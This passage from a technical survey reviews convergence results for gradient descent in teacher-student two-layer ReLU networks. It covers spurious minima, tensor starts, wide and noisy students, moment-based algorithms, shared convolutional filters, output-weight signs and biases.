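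For smooth activations such as the squared ReLU, Zhong and colleagues prove that gradient descent then converges exponentially if every step uses fresh samples. For the plain ReLU, they prove positive curvature near the teacher, but their convergence theorem does not apply because the kink makes the gradient on a finite sample jump as the weights move. Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for the plain ReLU. They bound the difference between the finite-sample gradient and the gradient of $L$ everywhere in the ball at once, so gradient descent can reuse the same data at every step. The student converges exponentially, down to an error that depends on the amount of data and noise.

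This gives recovery even for orthonormal teachers with 20 neurons, where gradient descent from Safran and Shamir's random starts fails in 94% of runs. However, it relies on moment estimates to get close enough to the teacher for local convergence, and these require knowing that the inputs are Gaussian. The experiments also give little evidence about when the tensor start is necessary, since both papers used only $k=5$. In a run by Zhang and colleagues with $d=10$ and 5,000 samples, a random start also led to exponential convergence, and the tensor start saved time only at the beginning. Zhong and colleagues found the same for the squared ReLU with known output weights, but when the output weights also started at random, training did not converge.

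### The mean-field argument for very wide students

A very wide student can escape spurious minima because it has neurons pointing in almost every direction. Chizat and Bach turned this idea into a convergence theorem in 2018 using the mean-field limit, which tracks the total length of the weight vectors pointing in each direction rather than the individual weights. The student's output is linear in this distribution of length, so the loss is convex in it. Spurious minima exist for narrow students because gradient descent can only move and rescale existing neurons and cannot add length in a direction that has none.

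At any spurious stationary point, there is a direction in which a new neuron would help. Let $\psi(\theta)$ be the growth rate of a very short extra student in direction $\theta$:

$$\psi(\theta)=\sum_{j=1}^k\|v_j\|\,l\big(\angle(\theta,v_j)\big)-\sum_{i=1}^n\|w_i\|\,l\big(\angle(\theta,w_i)\big).$$

The length conditions for a stationary point make $\psi$ zero in the direction of every existing student. Expanding the squared error then gives

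$$\sum_{j=1}^k\|v_j\|\,\psi(\bar v_j)=2L.$$

If the loss is positive, $\psi$ must therefore be positive in at least one teacher direction. At the spurious minimum for $k=6$, a short extra student would grow at a rate of about 0.034 if it pointed along $v_1$, the teacher weight that the reversed student fails to fit, but at only about 0.003 if it pointed along any other teacher weight.

With infinitely many neurons covering all directions, some neuron can always grow, so the flow cannot settle at a positive loss. Chizat and Bach's theorem shows that if the flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. The theorem gives no bound on how many neurons are enough. Covering all directions to within an angle $\delta$ takes on the order of $\delta^{-(d-1)}$ neurons, which is about a billion for $\delta=0.1$ and $d=10$.

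### A finite width, with a penalty

Akiyama and Suzuki (2021), in *On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, prove a version for finitely many neurons. They assume orthogonal teacher weights, noise-free data and inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere. The student also trains its output weights $a_i$, half of which start positive and half negative. The training objective is half the mean squared error plus the penalty

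$$\rho\sum_{i=1}^n|a_i|\,\|w_i\|,$$

which favours networks with few active neurons. With enough data and a small enough $\rho$, the best distribution of length contains exactly $k$ directions, and its distance from the teacher's is at most proportional to $\rho$.

Their Theorem 4.8 describes two phases of training. In the first, gradient descent explores until some neurons are close to each teacher direction. In the second, neurons far from all teacher directions shrink toward zero, and the objective converges exponentially. The penalty removes the cause of the inverse-cube slowdown. When two student neurons that share a teacher neuron tilt by $\delta$ to opposite sides, their total length increases by about $\delta^2/2$, so the penalty adds about $\rho\,\delta^2/2$ to the objective. This gives the otherwise flat direction positive curvature.

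The theorem does not require noise in the descent steps, but it requires an extremely wide student network. The student must have enough neurons to cover all directions, and the required width also contains a factor $e^{1/\eta^2}$, where the step-size parameter $\eta$ must be below $\rho^2/(8C^2)$ and $C$ is an upper bound on the objective during training. For $\rho=0.1$ and $C=1$, this factor exceeds $e^{640{,}000}$. In the paper's experiment with five teacher neurons in five dimensions and 100 data points, 100 student neurons were enough to fit the teacher well, but five were not. The exponential width is probably due more to the method of proof than to what training requires.

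### Polynomial width for orthonormal teachers

In *Learning Over-Parametrized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks beyond NTK*, Li, Ma and Zhang (2020) avoid exponential width. For orthonormal teacher weights, they prove that gradient descent from a random start brings the population loss of an over-parameterized student down to $o(1/d)$ in polynomial time and with polynomially many samples. They also prove that no kernel method with polynomially many features is as accurate.

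The networks in this theorem differ from those used to define $L$. Akiyama and Suzuki describe a teacher that is a positive combination of absolute values $|v_j\cdot x|$, and ReLU students whose output weights are proportional to their own lengths. This makes the problem easier in two ways. The first moment of such a teacher is zero, so there is no common pull on short students towards the average teacher direction. A student pointing opposite to a teacher weight also helps fit the teacher, because $|v\cdot x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(v\cdot x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-v\cdot x)$.

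The result bounds the loss but does not show that it reaches zero. The local theorem of Zhou and colleagues covers a similar pair of networks and might complete the argument, but they do not specify how small the loss must be for it to apply, so it is unclear whether $o(1/d)$ is small enough.

### Noisy descent without extra neurons

Random noise can also move a student out of a spurious minimum. Akiyama and Suzuki (2022), in *Excess Risk of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks in Teacher-Student Settings*, use a student with the same number of neurons as the teacher and train it in two phases. In the first phase, every step of gradient descent includes Gaussian noise with variance $2\eta/\beta$ in each coordinate, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The objective penalizes large weights, and the network's output uses clipped weights. After enough steps, every student neuron is close to a teacher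 neuron. The second phase continues without noise, penalty or clipping, and relies on the positive curvature near the teacher.

Choosing $\beta$ involves a trade-off. For small steps and a smooth objective, the weights eventually follow a distribution proportional to $e^{-\beta\times\text{objective}}$, so a large $\beta$ concentrates them where the objective is lowest. But the time to leave a spurious minimum typically grows exponentially with $\beta$ times the height of the surrounding barrier. Akiyama and Suzuki describe the total amount of computation as polynomial, but how useful this result is for large networks depends on how $\beta$ must grow with network size.

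Unlike their 2021 theorem, this approach needs no extra neurons and allows noisy data and non-orthogonal teacher weight vectors. The teacher's output weights may be $+1$ or $-1$. The smallest singular value of the teacher matrix must exceed a fixed positive number, which rules out linearly dependent weight vectors.

### Is the learning problem itself hard?

Gradient descent can fail on problems that other algorithms solve efficiently. Tensor initialization already shows this for well-separated teacher weights. In October 2026, Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, removed the separation requirement. The theorem covers every teacher of the form

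$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_i\cdot x),\qquad a_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i a_i\le1,\quad \|u_i\|=1,$$

even if the directions $u_i$ are linearly dependent or arbitrarily close together. With high probability, the algorithm finds a network with mean squared error at most $\varepsilon$, using time and samples polynomial in $d$, $k$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The resulting network has at most $k+\min\{k,d\}$ neurons, all with nonnegative output weights. For $k$ teacher weights of length 1, one divides the outputs by $k$ first. This changes the error by a factor of $k^2$, so the cost remains polynomial.

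Zheng's algorithm uses moments of high even degree. After rescaling, the moment of degree $2j$ is the sum over $i$ of $a_i$ times the $2j$-fold tensor product of $u_i$ with itself. Higher degrees separate similar directions better. For two unit vectors 10 degrees apart, the inner product of their tensor products is 0.97 at degree 2 but about 0.22 at degree 100. The full tensors would have $d^{2j}$ entries, so the algorithm builds them one index at a time and keeps at most $k$ dimensions at each stage. It then magnifies the neighbourhood of each estimated direction to refine the estimate, and finds the output weights by solving a convex problem.

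Zheng's result also applies to the three-neuron planar teacher of Zimmermann and colleagues, for which a spurious minimum persists at every student width. The difficulty there comes from gradient descent, since another algorithm has a polynomial guarantee for the whole class. However, the main guarantee is for prediction error, and a small error does not imply that each student neuron matches a teacher neuron, because two nearly identical teacher neurons can behave almost like one.

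Positive output weights matter because they prevent the even moments from cancelling. With mixed signs, they can cancel. Take eight neurons at 45-degree intervals in a plane, with output weights alternating between $+1$ and $-1$. The teacher's output is

$$|x_1|+|x_2|-\frac{|x_1+x_2|}{\sqrt2}-\frac{|x_1-x_2|}{\sqrt2},$$

and its moments of degree one, two and three are all zero. If the plane is unknown, a random student direction has a component of order $1/\sqrt d$ in it, and the teacher's effect on a short student starts at degree four, so it is only of order $1/d^2$. With $k$ neurons arranged in this way, for $k$ divisible by four, the first nonzero moment has degree $k/2$, and the initial effect is of order $d^{-k/4}$.

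In 2020, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues used cancellations of this kind to prove a lower bound for statistical-query algorithms, which learn only from approximate averages over the data. For these algorithms, the complexity of learning general sums of $k$ ReLU neurons is at least $d$ raised to a power proportional to $k$. They include standard moment methods, as well as gradient descent when its gradients are only approximate averages. The bound does not apply to other kinds of algorithms.

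The tensor method of Zhong and colleagues also recovers output weights of both signs if the teacher directions are linearly independent and well conditioned, so mixed signs alone do not make the problem hard. The eight directions in the example are linearly dependent, which allows their moments to cancel.

### Assumptions and conclusions compared

None of these results shows that plain gradient descent from a random start recovers a teacher with three or more neurons.

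| Method | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow from almost any start (Li and colleagues) | $n=k=2$, teacher weights of length 1 at most 90° apart | Recovery, with no time bound |
| Tensor start, then gradient descent (Zhong and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues) | $n=k\le d$, linearly independent teacher weights | Recovery up to sampling error; cost polynomial in $k$, $\kappa$ and $\lambda$ |
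| Very wide student with a penalty (Akiyama and Suzuki, 2021) | Orthogonal teacher, noise-free data, exponential width | Teacher recovered up to an error set by the penalty |
| Wide student from a random start (Li, Ma and Zhang) | Orthonormal absolute-value teacher | Loss of $o(1/d)$ in polynomial time |
| Noisy, then plain gradient descent (Akiyama and Suzuki, 2022) | $n=k\le d$, smallest singular value above a fixed bound | Student ends near the teacher; Akiyama and Suzuki describe the cost as polynomial |
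| High-degree moments, no gradient descent (Zheng) | Nonnegative output weights, any directions | Small prediction error in polynomial time |

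## Finite data, output weights, shared filters and biases

The loss $L$ averages over infinitely many inputs, all output weights are 1, and neither network has biases or shared filters. Theorists have relaxed each of these assumptions, mostly in networks with one or two distinct weight vectors.

### Finite data

In practice the student trains on $N$ samples $x_1,\dots,x_N$. For one neuron, the gradient of the empirical loss is

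$$\nabla\hat L(w)=\frac1N\sum_{i\,:\,w\cdot x_i>0}\big(w\cdot x_i-\mathrm{ReLU}(v\cdot x_i)\big)\,x_i.$$

The expected value of the empirical gradient is $\nabla L(w)$. At a fixed $w$, the two typically differ by order $\sqrt{d/N}\,\|w-v\|$, so $N$ has to be a large enough multiple of $d$. The factor $\|w-v\|$ appears because the teacher's outputs contain no noise. The student's errors and the sampling error therefore shrink together as the student approaches the teacher, so finite data can be enough for exact recovery.

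In the angle formula, the fraction of samples that activate both neurons replaces $(\pi-t)/(2\pi)$. At an angle of 170 degrees, only about 28 of 1,000 samples activate both, so the estimate is noisy. In simulations for *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*, Tian found that the formula's error fell as the sample size increased and grew as the angle approached 180 degrees.

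Training reuses the same samples, so a proof has to bound the difference between the empirical and population gradients at every point gradient descent could reach. The empirical gradient is also discontinuous where a ReLU switches on or off for a sample. The argument that gradient descent avoids strict saddles from almost every starting point requires a smooth flow, so it no longer applies directly.

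Soltanolkotabi (2017), in *Learning ReLUs via Gradient Descent*, proves recovery for one neuron that starts at exactly zero. If the ReLU has slope 1 at zero and the learning rate is 2, the first step leads to

$$w=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (v\cdot x_i)\,x_i+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N |v\cdot x_i|\,x_i.$$

The first sum is close to $v$. The second is close to zero, because $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely. One step therefore takes the student near the teacher, and each later step at least halves the remaining distance, so 20 steps reduce it by a factor of a million. (The printed gradient formula makes the later steps twice as long. That must be a slip, since a student with the right direction and the wrong length would then overshoot by the same amount forever.)

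The theorem requires $N$ to exceed a constant times the number of samples needed for a linear model, which is about $d$ if nothing is known about $v$. If $v$ has only $s$ nonzero coordinates, on the order of $s\log(d/s)$ samples are enough. Gradient descent then has to project the weights after each step onto a set whose size depends on $v$, so one must know, for example, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s coordinates.

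Starting at zero does not work for several student neurons with equal output weights. They all receive the same gradient and remain identical, so two of them would end at the saddle on the bisector. Spurious minima can also persist with more data. For $k=6$, the loss $L$ is higher on a small sphere around a spurious minimum than at its centre. With enough samples, the empirical loss is close to $L$ everywhere on and inside the sphere, so it also has a local minimum there, with a positive loss.

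### One filter on separate patches

A convolutional network applies one weight vector, called a filter, to many parts of the input, called patches. In *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*, Brutzkus and Globerson study a student that applies a filter $w$ to $k$ non-overlapping patches. The teacher does the same with a filter $v$, which here has norm 1. Both networks average the outputs of their $k$ neurons instead of adding them, which only rescales the loss.

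Neurons on different patches are orthogonal whatever the filter is, so the angles between students never change. If the filter $w$ has length $r$ and makes an angle $t$ with $v$, their loss becomes

$$L=k\Big(\frac{r^2}{4}-r\,l(t)+\frac14\Big)+\frac{k(k-1)}{4\pi}(r-1)^2.$$

The first part is $k$ times the one-neuron loss. The second comes from pairs of different patches and depends only on the length. The angle therefore falls as it does for one neuron, but the behaviour opposite the teacher changes. A single student that starts there shrinks to zero, while for $k\ge2$ the second term holds the filter at a stationary point

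$$w=-\frac{k-1}{k-1+\pi}\,v.$$

This saddle has no direction of negative curvature, because the loss falls only as the cube of the angle away from it. Only filters that start exactly opposite to $v$ converge to it, but those that start nearby escape slowly. For $k=2$, a filter with the saddle's length that starts 0.01 radians from the opposite direction takes about 75 units of time to become perpendicular to $v$. The delay is inversely proportional to this starting angle, whereas near a strict saddle it grows only logarithmically as the angle shrinks.

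Brutzkus and Globerson prove that, for any $\delta>0$, gradient descent from a random unit-norm filter reaches a loss of order $\epsilon$ in $O(1/\epsilon^2)$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$, for a suitable learning rate and small enough $\epsilon$. The bound is loose near the end of training, where convergence is exponential because the curvature at $v$ is at least $k/2$ in every direction.

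They show that even approximate minimization is NP-complete for arbitrary inputs. They also ran AdaGrad, a variant of gradient descent, on a training set of 800 points built from a hard combinatorial problem, and it stopped at a loss of about 0.06. On 800 Gaussian inputs labelled by the same teacher, AdaGrad recovered the filter.

Spurious minima reappear when patches overlap. Brutzkus and Globerson consider a two-weight filter that moves along the input one position at a time, with a teacher filter proportional to $(-1,1)$. With probability at least 1/4, gradient descent from a random start stays in a quadrant that does not contain the teacher filter.

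With three inputs there are two neurons, and the teacher weights $(-1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ and $(0,-1,1)/\sqrt2$ are 120 degrees apart. Two free student neurons have no spurious minimum at this angle, under the extended classification of Li and colleagues. The shared filter has a spurious minimum at about $-0.55$ times the teacher's filter, with $L\approx0.39$. Free neurons at this point would each turn towards the other's teacher weight, but when they share a filter, their changes to it cancel.

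In experiments with more than 1,200 teacher filters of various sizes and overlaps, the probability of recovery was always at least 1/17. At that rate, 50 independent starts would all fail only about 5% of the time.

### A shared filter with trained output weights

Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN*, return to separate patches but also train the output weights. The student computes $\sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x^{(i)})$, where $x^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th patch, and the teacher has output weights $a_i^*$. They normalize the filter to length 1, so only its direction matters. The force that turns $w$ towards $v$ is now

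$$(a\cdot a^*)\,\frac{(\pi-t)\sin t}{2\pi}.$$

If $a\cdot a^*$ is positive, the angle falls as before. If it is negative, the filter turns away from the teacher. When it stays negative, the angle approaches 180 degrees, and the output weights converge to

$$a=\big(\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+(\pi-1)I\big)^{-1}\big(\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top-I\big)a^*,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. In this solution, the average output weight is $\frac{k-1}{k-1+\pi}$ times the teacher's. The deviations from the average have the wrong sign and about 0.47 times the right size. Reversing both the filter and these deviations leaves the linear half of each ReLU with the right sign, at the cost of errors in the absolute-value half.

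The point is a spurious minimum only if $a\cdot a^*$ is negative there. Substituting the formula for $a$ turns this into a condition on the teacher's output weights:

$$\rho=\frac{(\sum_i a_i^*)^2}{\sum_i (a_i^*)^2}<1+\frac{k-1}{\pi}.$$

If all the teacher's output weights are equal, then $\rho=k$ and the condition fails for every $k\ge2$. This agrees with the result of Brutzkus and Globerson. If the output weights add up to zero, the minimum always exists.

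Du and colleagues ran 5,000 random starts for each setting, with patches of size 6. This table shows the share that recovered the teacher, next to the threshold from the condition above:

| $k$ | Threshold for $\rho$ | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=1$ | $\rho=4$ | $\rho=9$ | $\rho=16$ | $\rho=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.6 | 50% | 55% | 73% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 49 | 16.3 | 50% | 53% | 61% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
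| 100 | 32.5 | 50% | 50% | 57% | 63% | 75% | 90% |

Every run above the threshold succeeded. At $k=49$ and $\rho=16$, just below the threshold, the minimum still exists, but none of the 5,000 runs reached it, apparently because its basin is too small.

Their Theorem 4.1 guarantees recovery if the filter starts less than 90 degrees from the teacher's, $a\cdot a^*$ is positive, and the sum of the student's output weights is no larger in absolute value than the sum of the teacher's. Given a random filter $w$ and sufficiently small random output weights $a$, one of the four starts $(\pm w,\pm a)$ meets these conditions, so four runs are enough. When $\rho$ is close to zero, one of the four starts leads to the spurious minimum with high probability, so random starts fail a constant share of the time.

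Independent restarts also work. If each run succeeds with probability at least one half, the chance that ten runs all fail is less than 1 in 1,000, and the final loss shows which runs succeeded. Restarts are less useful for separate neurons with orthonormal teachers. At $k=20$, about 6% of runs succeed, so a 95% chance of recovery requires about 50 runs.

### Separate neurons with output weights of both signs

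For separate neurons, output weights multiply every pair term in the loss. A student neuron with a positive output weight is attracted to teacher neurons with positive output weights and repelled by those with negative ones. Two student neurons repel each other if their output weights have the same sign and attract each other if the signs differ.

In *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*, Tian simulated networks with fixed output weights. When all the output weights were positive, the student recovered the teacher, and it converged faster with larger weights. When some were negative, the student failed to recover the teacher, even if it had the same output weights as the teacher. One possible cause is the spurious minima that Sandbrink and colleagues found for two neurons of opposite sign. Mixed signs can also make the learning problem computationally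 hard.

Part of the global convergence proof also fails. The previous section's bound on the student weights requires the neurons' outputs to be nonnegative. Two student neurons with the same weight vector and opposite output weights cancel exactly, however large the weight vector is, so a bounded loss no longer implies bounded weights.

Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, analyse the simplest teacher of this kind, the linear function $v\cdot x$, which equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(v\cdot x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-v\cdot x)$. The student is $a_1\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1\cdot x)-a_2\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2\cdot x)$, with all weights trained. Their Theorem 1 states that for positive $a_1$ and $a_2$, every stationary point is either an exact solution, with $a_1w_1=v$ and $a_2w_2=-v$, or has

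$$a_1w_1=(c+1)v,\qquad a_2w_2=c\,v,\qquad c>0\ \text{ or }\ c<-1.$$

For $c>0$, both student neurons point along $v$, and the difference of their outputs is $\mathrm{ReLU}(v\cdot x)$. The student network matches the teacher on half of the inputs and outputs zero on the other half. For $c<-1$, the two halves swap. In both cases, the loss is half its value at zero weights.

These saddles have no negative curvature, unlike the ones on the bisector for two positive teacher neurons, because the target $v\cdot x$ vanishes on the students' shared hyperplane. If $v$ has length 1, $a_1=a_2=1$ and both students move sideways by $\varepsilon$, the loss changes by only

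$$-\frac{\varepsilon^3}{6\pi c^2(c+1)^2}$$

to leading order. The force pushing the students away from the saddle is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. For $c=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, escape takes about 500 units of time, so a run can look as if it had converged. Tinaz and colleagues show a run with fixed output weights that started near $1.5v$ and stalled at such a saddle.

Small starting weights avoid these saddles. For a short student, the angle dependence drops out of the pull from the teacher, because the contributions of the two opposite teacher neurons add up to $\frac12v$ at every angle. The first student therefore turns towards $v$ and the second towards $-v$. The weights then grow while the angle between the students stays above 90 degrees, which keeps them away from the saddles, where that angle is zero. In this region

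$$\|\nabla L\|^2\ge0.05\,\min(a_1^2,a_2^2)\,L,$$

so the loss falls exponentially once the output weights have grown.

Theorem 2 proves this for finite data. With at least $Cd$ Gaussian samples, reused at every step, gradient descent recovers the target with probability at least $1-Ce^{-cd}$. This sample requirement is optimal up to the constant. Earlier local theorems with finite data do not cover this case, because they require linearly independent teacher weights.

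The paper describes the starting scale as moderately small because it does not depend on the dimension, but for a target of length 1, the constants in the proof put it near $10^{-357}$. The experiments multiplied a standard initialization by $10^{-8}$ and 1.

The theorem also assumes that the two output weights start with opposite signs. If the signs are random, they match in half of the starts, and in the experiments those runs got stuck. A wider student network rarely has this problem. In a run with four student neurons, the neurons with positive output weights together recovered $v$, and those with negative output weights together recovered $-v$.

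### How the balance between layers changes the speed

Training the output weights also changes how fast a neuron turns. Multiplying $w$ by a positive number and dividing $a$ by the same number leaves the neuron's output unchanged, but gradient flow treats the two versions differently. It conserves the imbalance

$$D=a^2-\|w\|^2.$$

Wang analyses one student with coefficient $q=a\|w\|>0$ and a teacher of length 1, for which the equations are

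$$\frac{dq}{d\tau}=\big(a^2+\|w\|^2\big)\Big(l(t)-\frac q2\Big),\qquad \frac{dt}{d\tau}=-\frac{a}{\|w\|}\cdot\frac{(\pi-t)\sin t}{2\pi}.$$

The angle equation is the same as for a fixed output weight, except that $a/\|w\|$ replaces $1/\|w\|$. Changing the sign of $D$ leaves the growth rate unchanged at a given $q$ and $t$ but greatly changes the turning speed. With $q=1$, a student with $D=32$ turns about 1,000 times as fast as one with $D=-32$. Wang proves that, for large $|D|$, bringing $\cos t$ within $\epsilon$ of 1 takes time of order $|D|^{-1}\log(1/\epsilon)$ if $D$ is positive and $|D|\log(1/\epsilon)$ if it is negative.

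For a balanced student ($D=0$), short weights no longer change direction faster than long ones. Their coefficient also grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so training from small weights starts with a plateau that is absent when the output weights are fixed. The length of the growth phase that Tinaz and colleagues describe is also logarithmic in the starting scale.

The imbalance can also determine which neurons learn. Wang starts $m$ student neurons with the same direction, at most 60 degrees from the teacher, and the same coefficient $1/m$. If they all have the same imbalance, each learns an equal share of the teacher. If one has a large positive imbalance and the others have the opposite imbalance, the first neuron's coefficient reaches 1 and the others' fall to zero.

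The fast neuron removes most of the error before the other students have turned. Their total later rotation is at most of order $1/D^2$, so they remain at an angle to the teacher neuron and can't share its output with the fast one. The loss therefore falls exponentially, without the inverse-cube slowdown.

### One neuron with a bias

A neuron with bias $b$ outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)$, so its hyperplane is at a distance $|b|/\|w\|$ from the origin. The expected product of two neurons depends on these distances as well as on the angle, so the angle formula no longer applies. Neurons with nonzero bias are also no longer active on half of the inputs.

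In *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir classify the stationary points for inputs in a ball of radius $c$ with density bounded below. Besides the teacher, they find every student with

$$-\frac{b}{\|w\|}\ge c,$$

along with those that have $w=0$ and $b<0$. These students output zero on all inputs, so the loss is completely flat around most of them. Unlike strict saddles, they fill a cone of positive volume, and gradient descent that starts inside it never moves.

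Gaussian inputs have no maximum length, so the gradient in the cone is exponentially small instead of zero. A neuron with $\|w\|=1$ and $b=-5$ is active on about three in ten million inputs, too few for the difference to matter in practice.

The initial value of the bias therefore matters. If every weight and the bias are drawn uniformly from between $-1$ and $1$, and the inputs are uniform in a ball of radius $\epsilon$, the student is stuck from the start with probability above $\frac12-\epsilon\sqrt d$. For $d=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this lower bound is 40%.

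Starting the bias at zero helps unless the teacher's own bias is very negative. Vardi and colleagues construct a teacher that is active only on a thin cap of the ball. Nearly half of randomly initialized students are inactive on that cap, so their gradients contain no information about the teacher's direction and they never recover it. The harm is small for uniform inputs, because a student that outputs zero everywhere has a loss exponentially small in $d$, but it can be large if the inputs are concentrated on the cap.

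Their main positive result replaces the angle argument with a comparison of losses. If the student starts with a lower loss than a network that outputs zero everywhere, gradient descent with a small enough learning rate converges to the teacher exponentially fast. The loss keeps falling, so the student can't enter the cone, where the loss equals the zero network's. A loss below this level also guarantees that some inputs activate both neurons, which is enough to move the student towards the teacher.

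A short random weight with zero bias usually meets this condition. The expected product with the teacher lowers the loss in proportion to $\|w\|$, while the student's squared output raises it only in proportion to $\|w\|^2$. If the teacher's bias is not too negative and the inputs have enough density near the origin, the probability of meeting the condition is exponentially close to 1 in the dimension.

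The same argument works without biases. For inputs that are not rotationally symmetric, it raises the guaranteed probability of recovering a single neuron from about one half to nearly 1.
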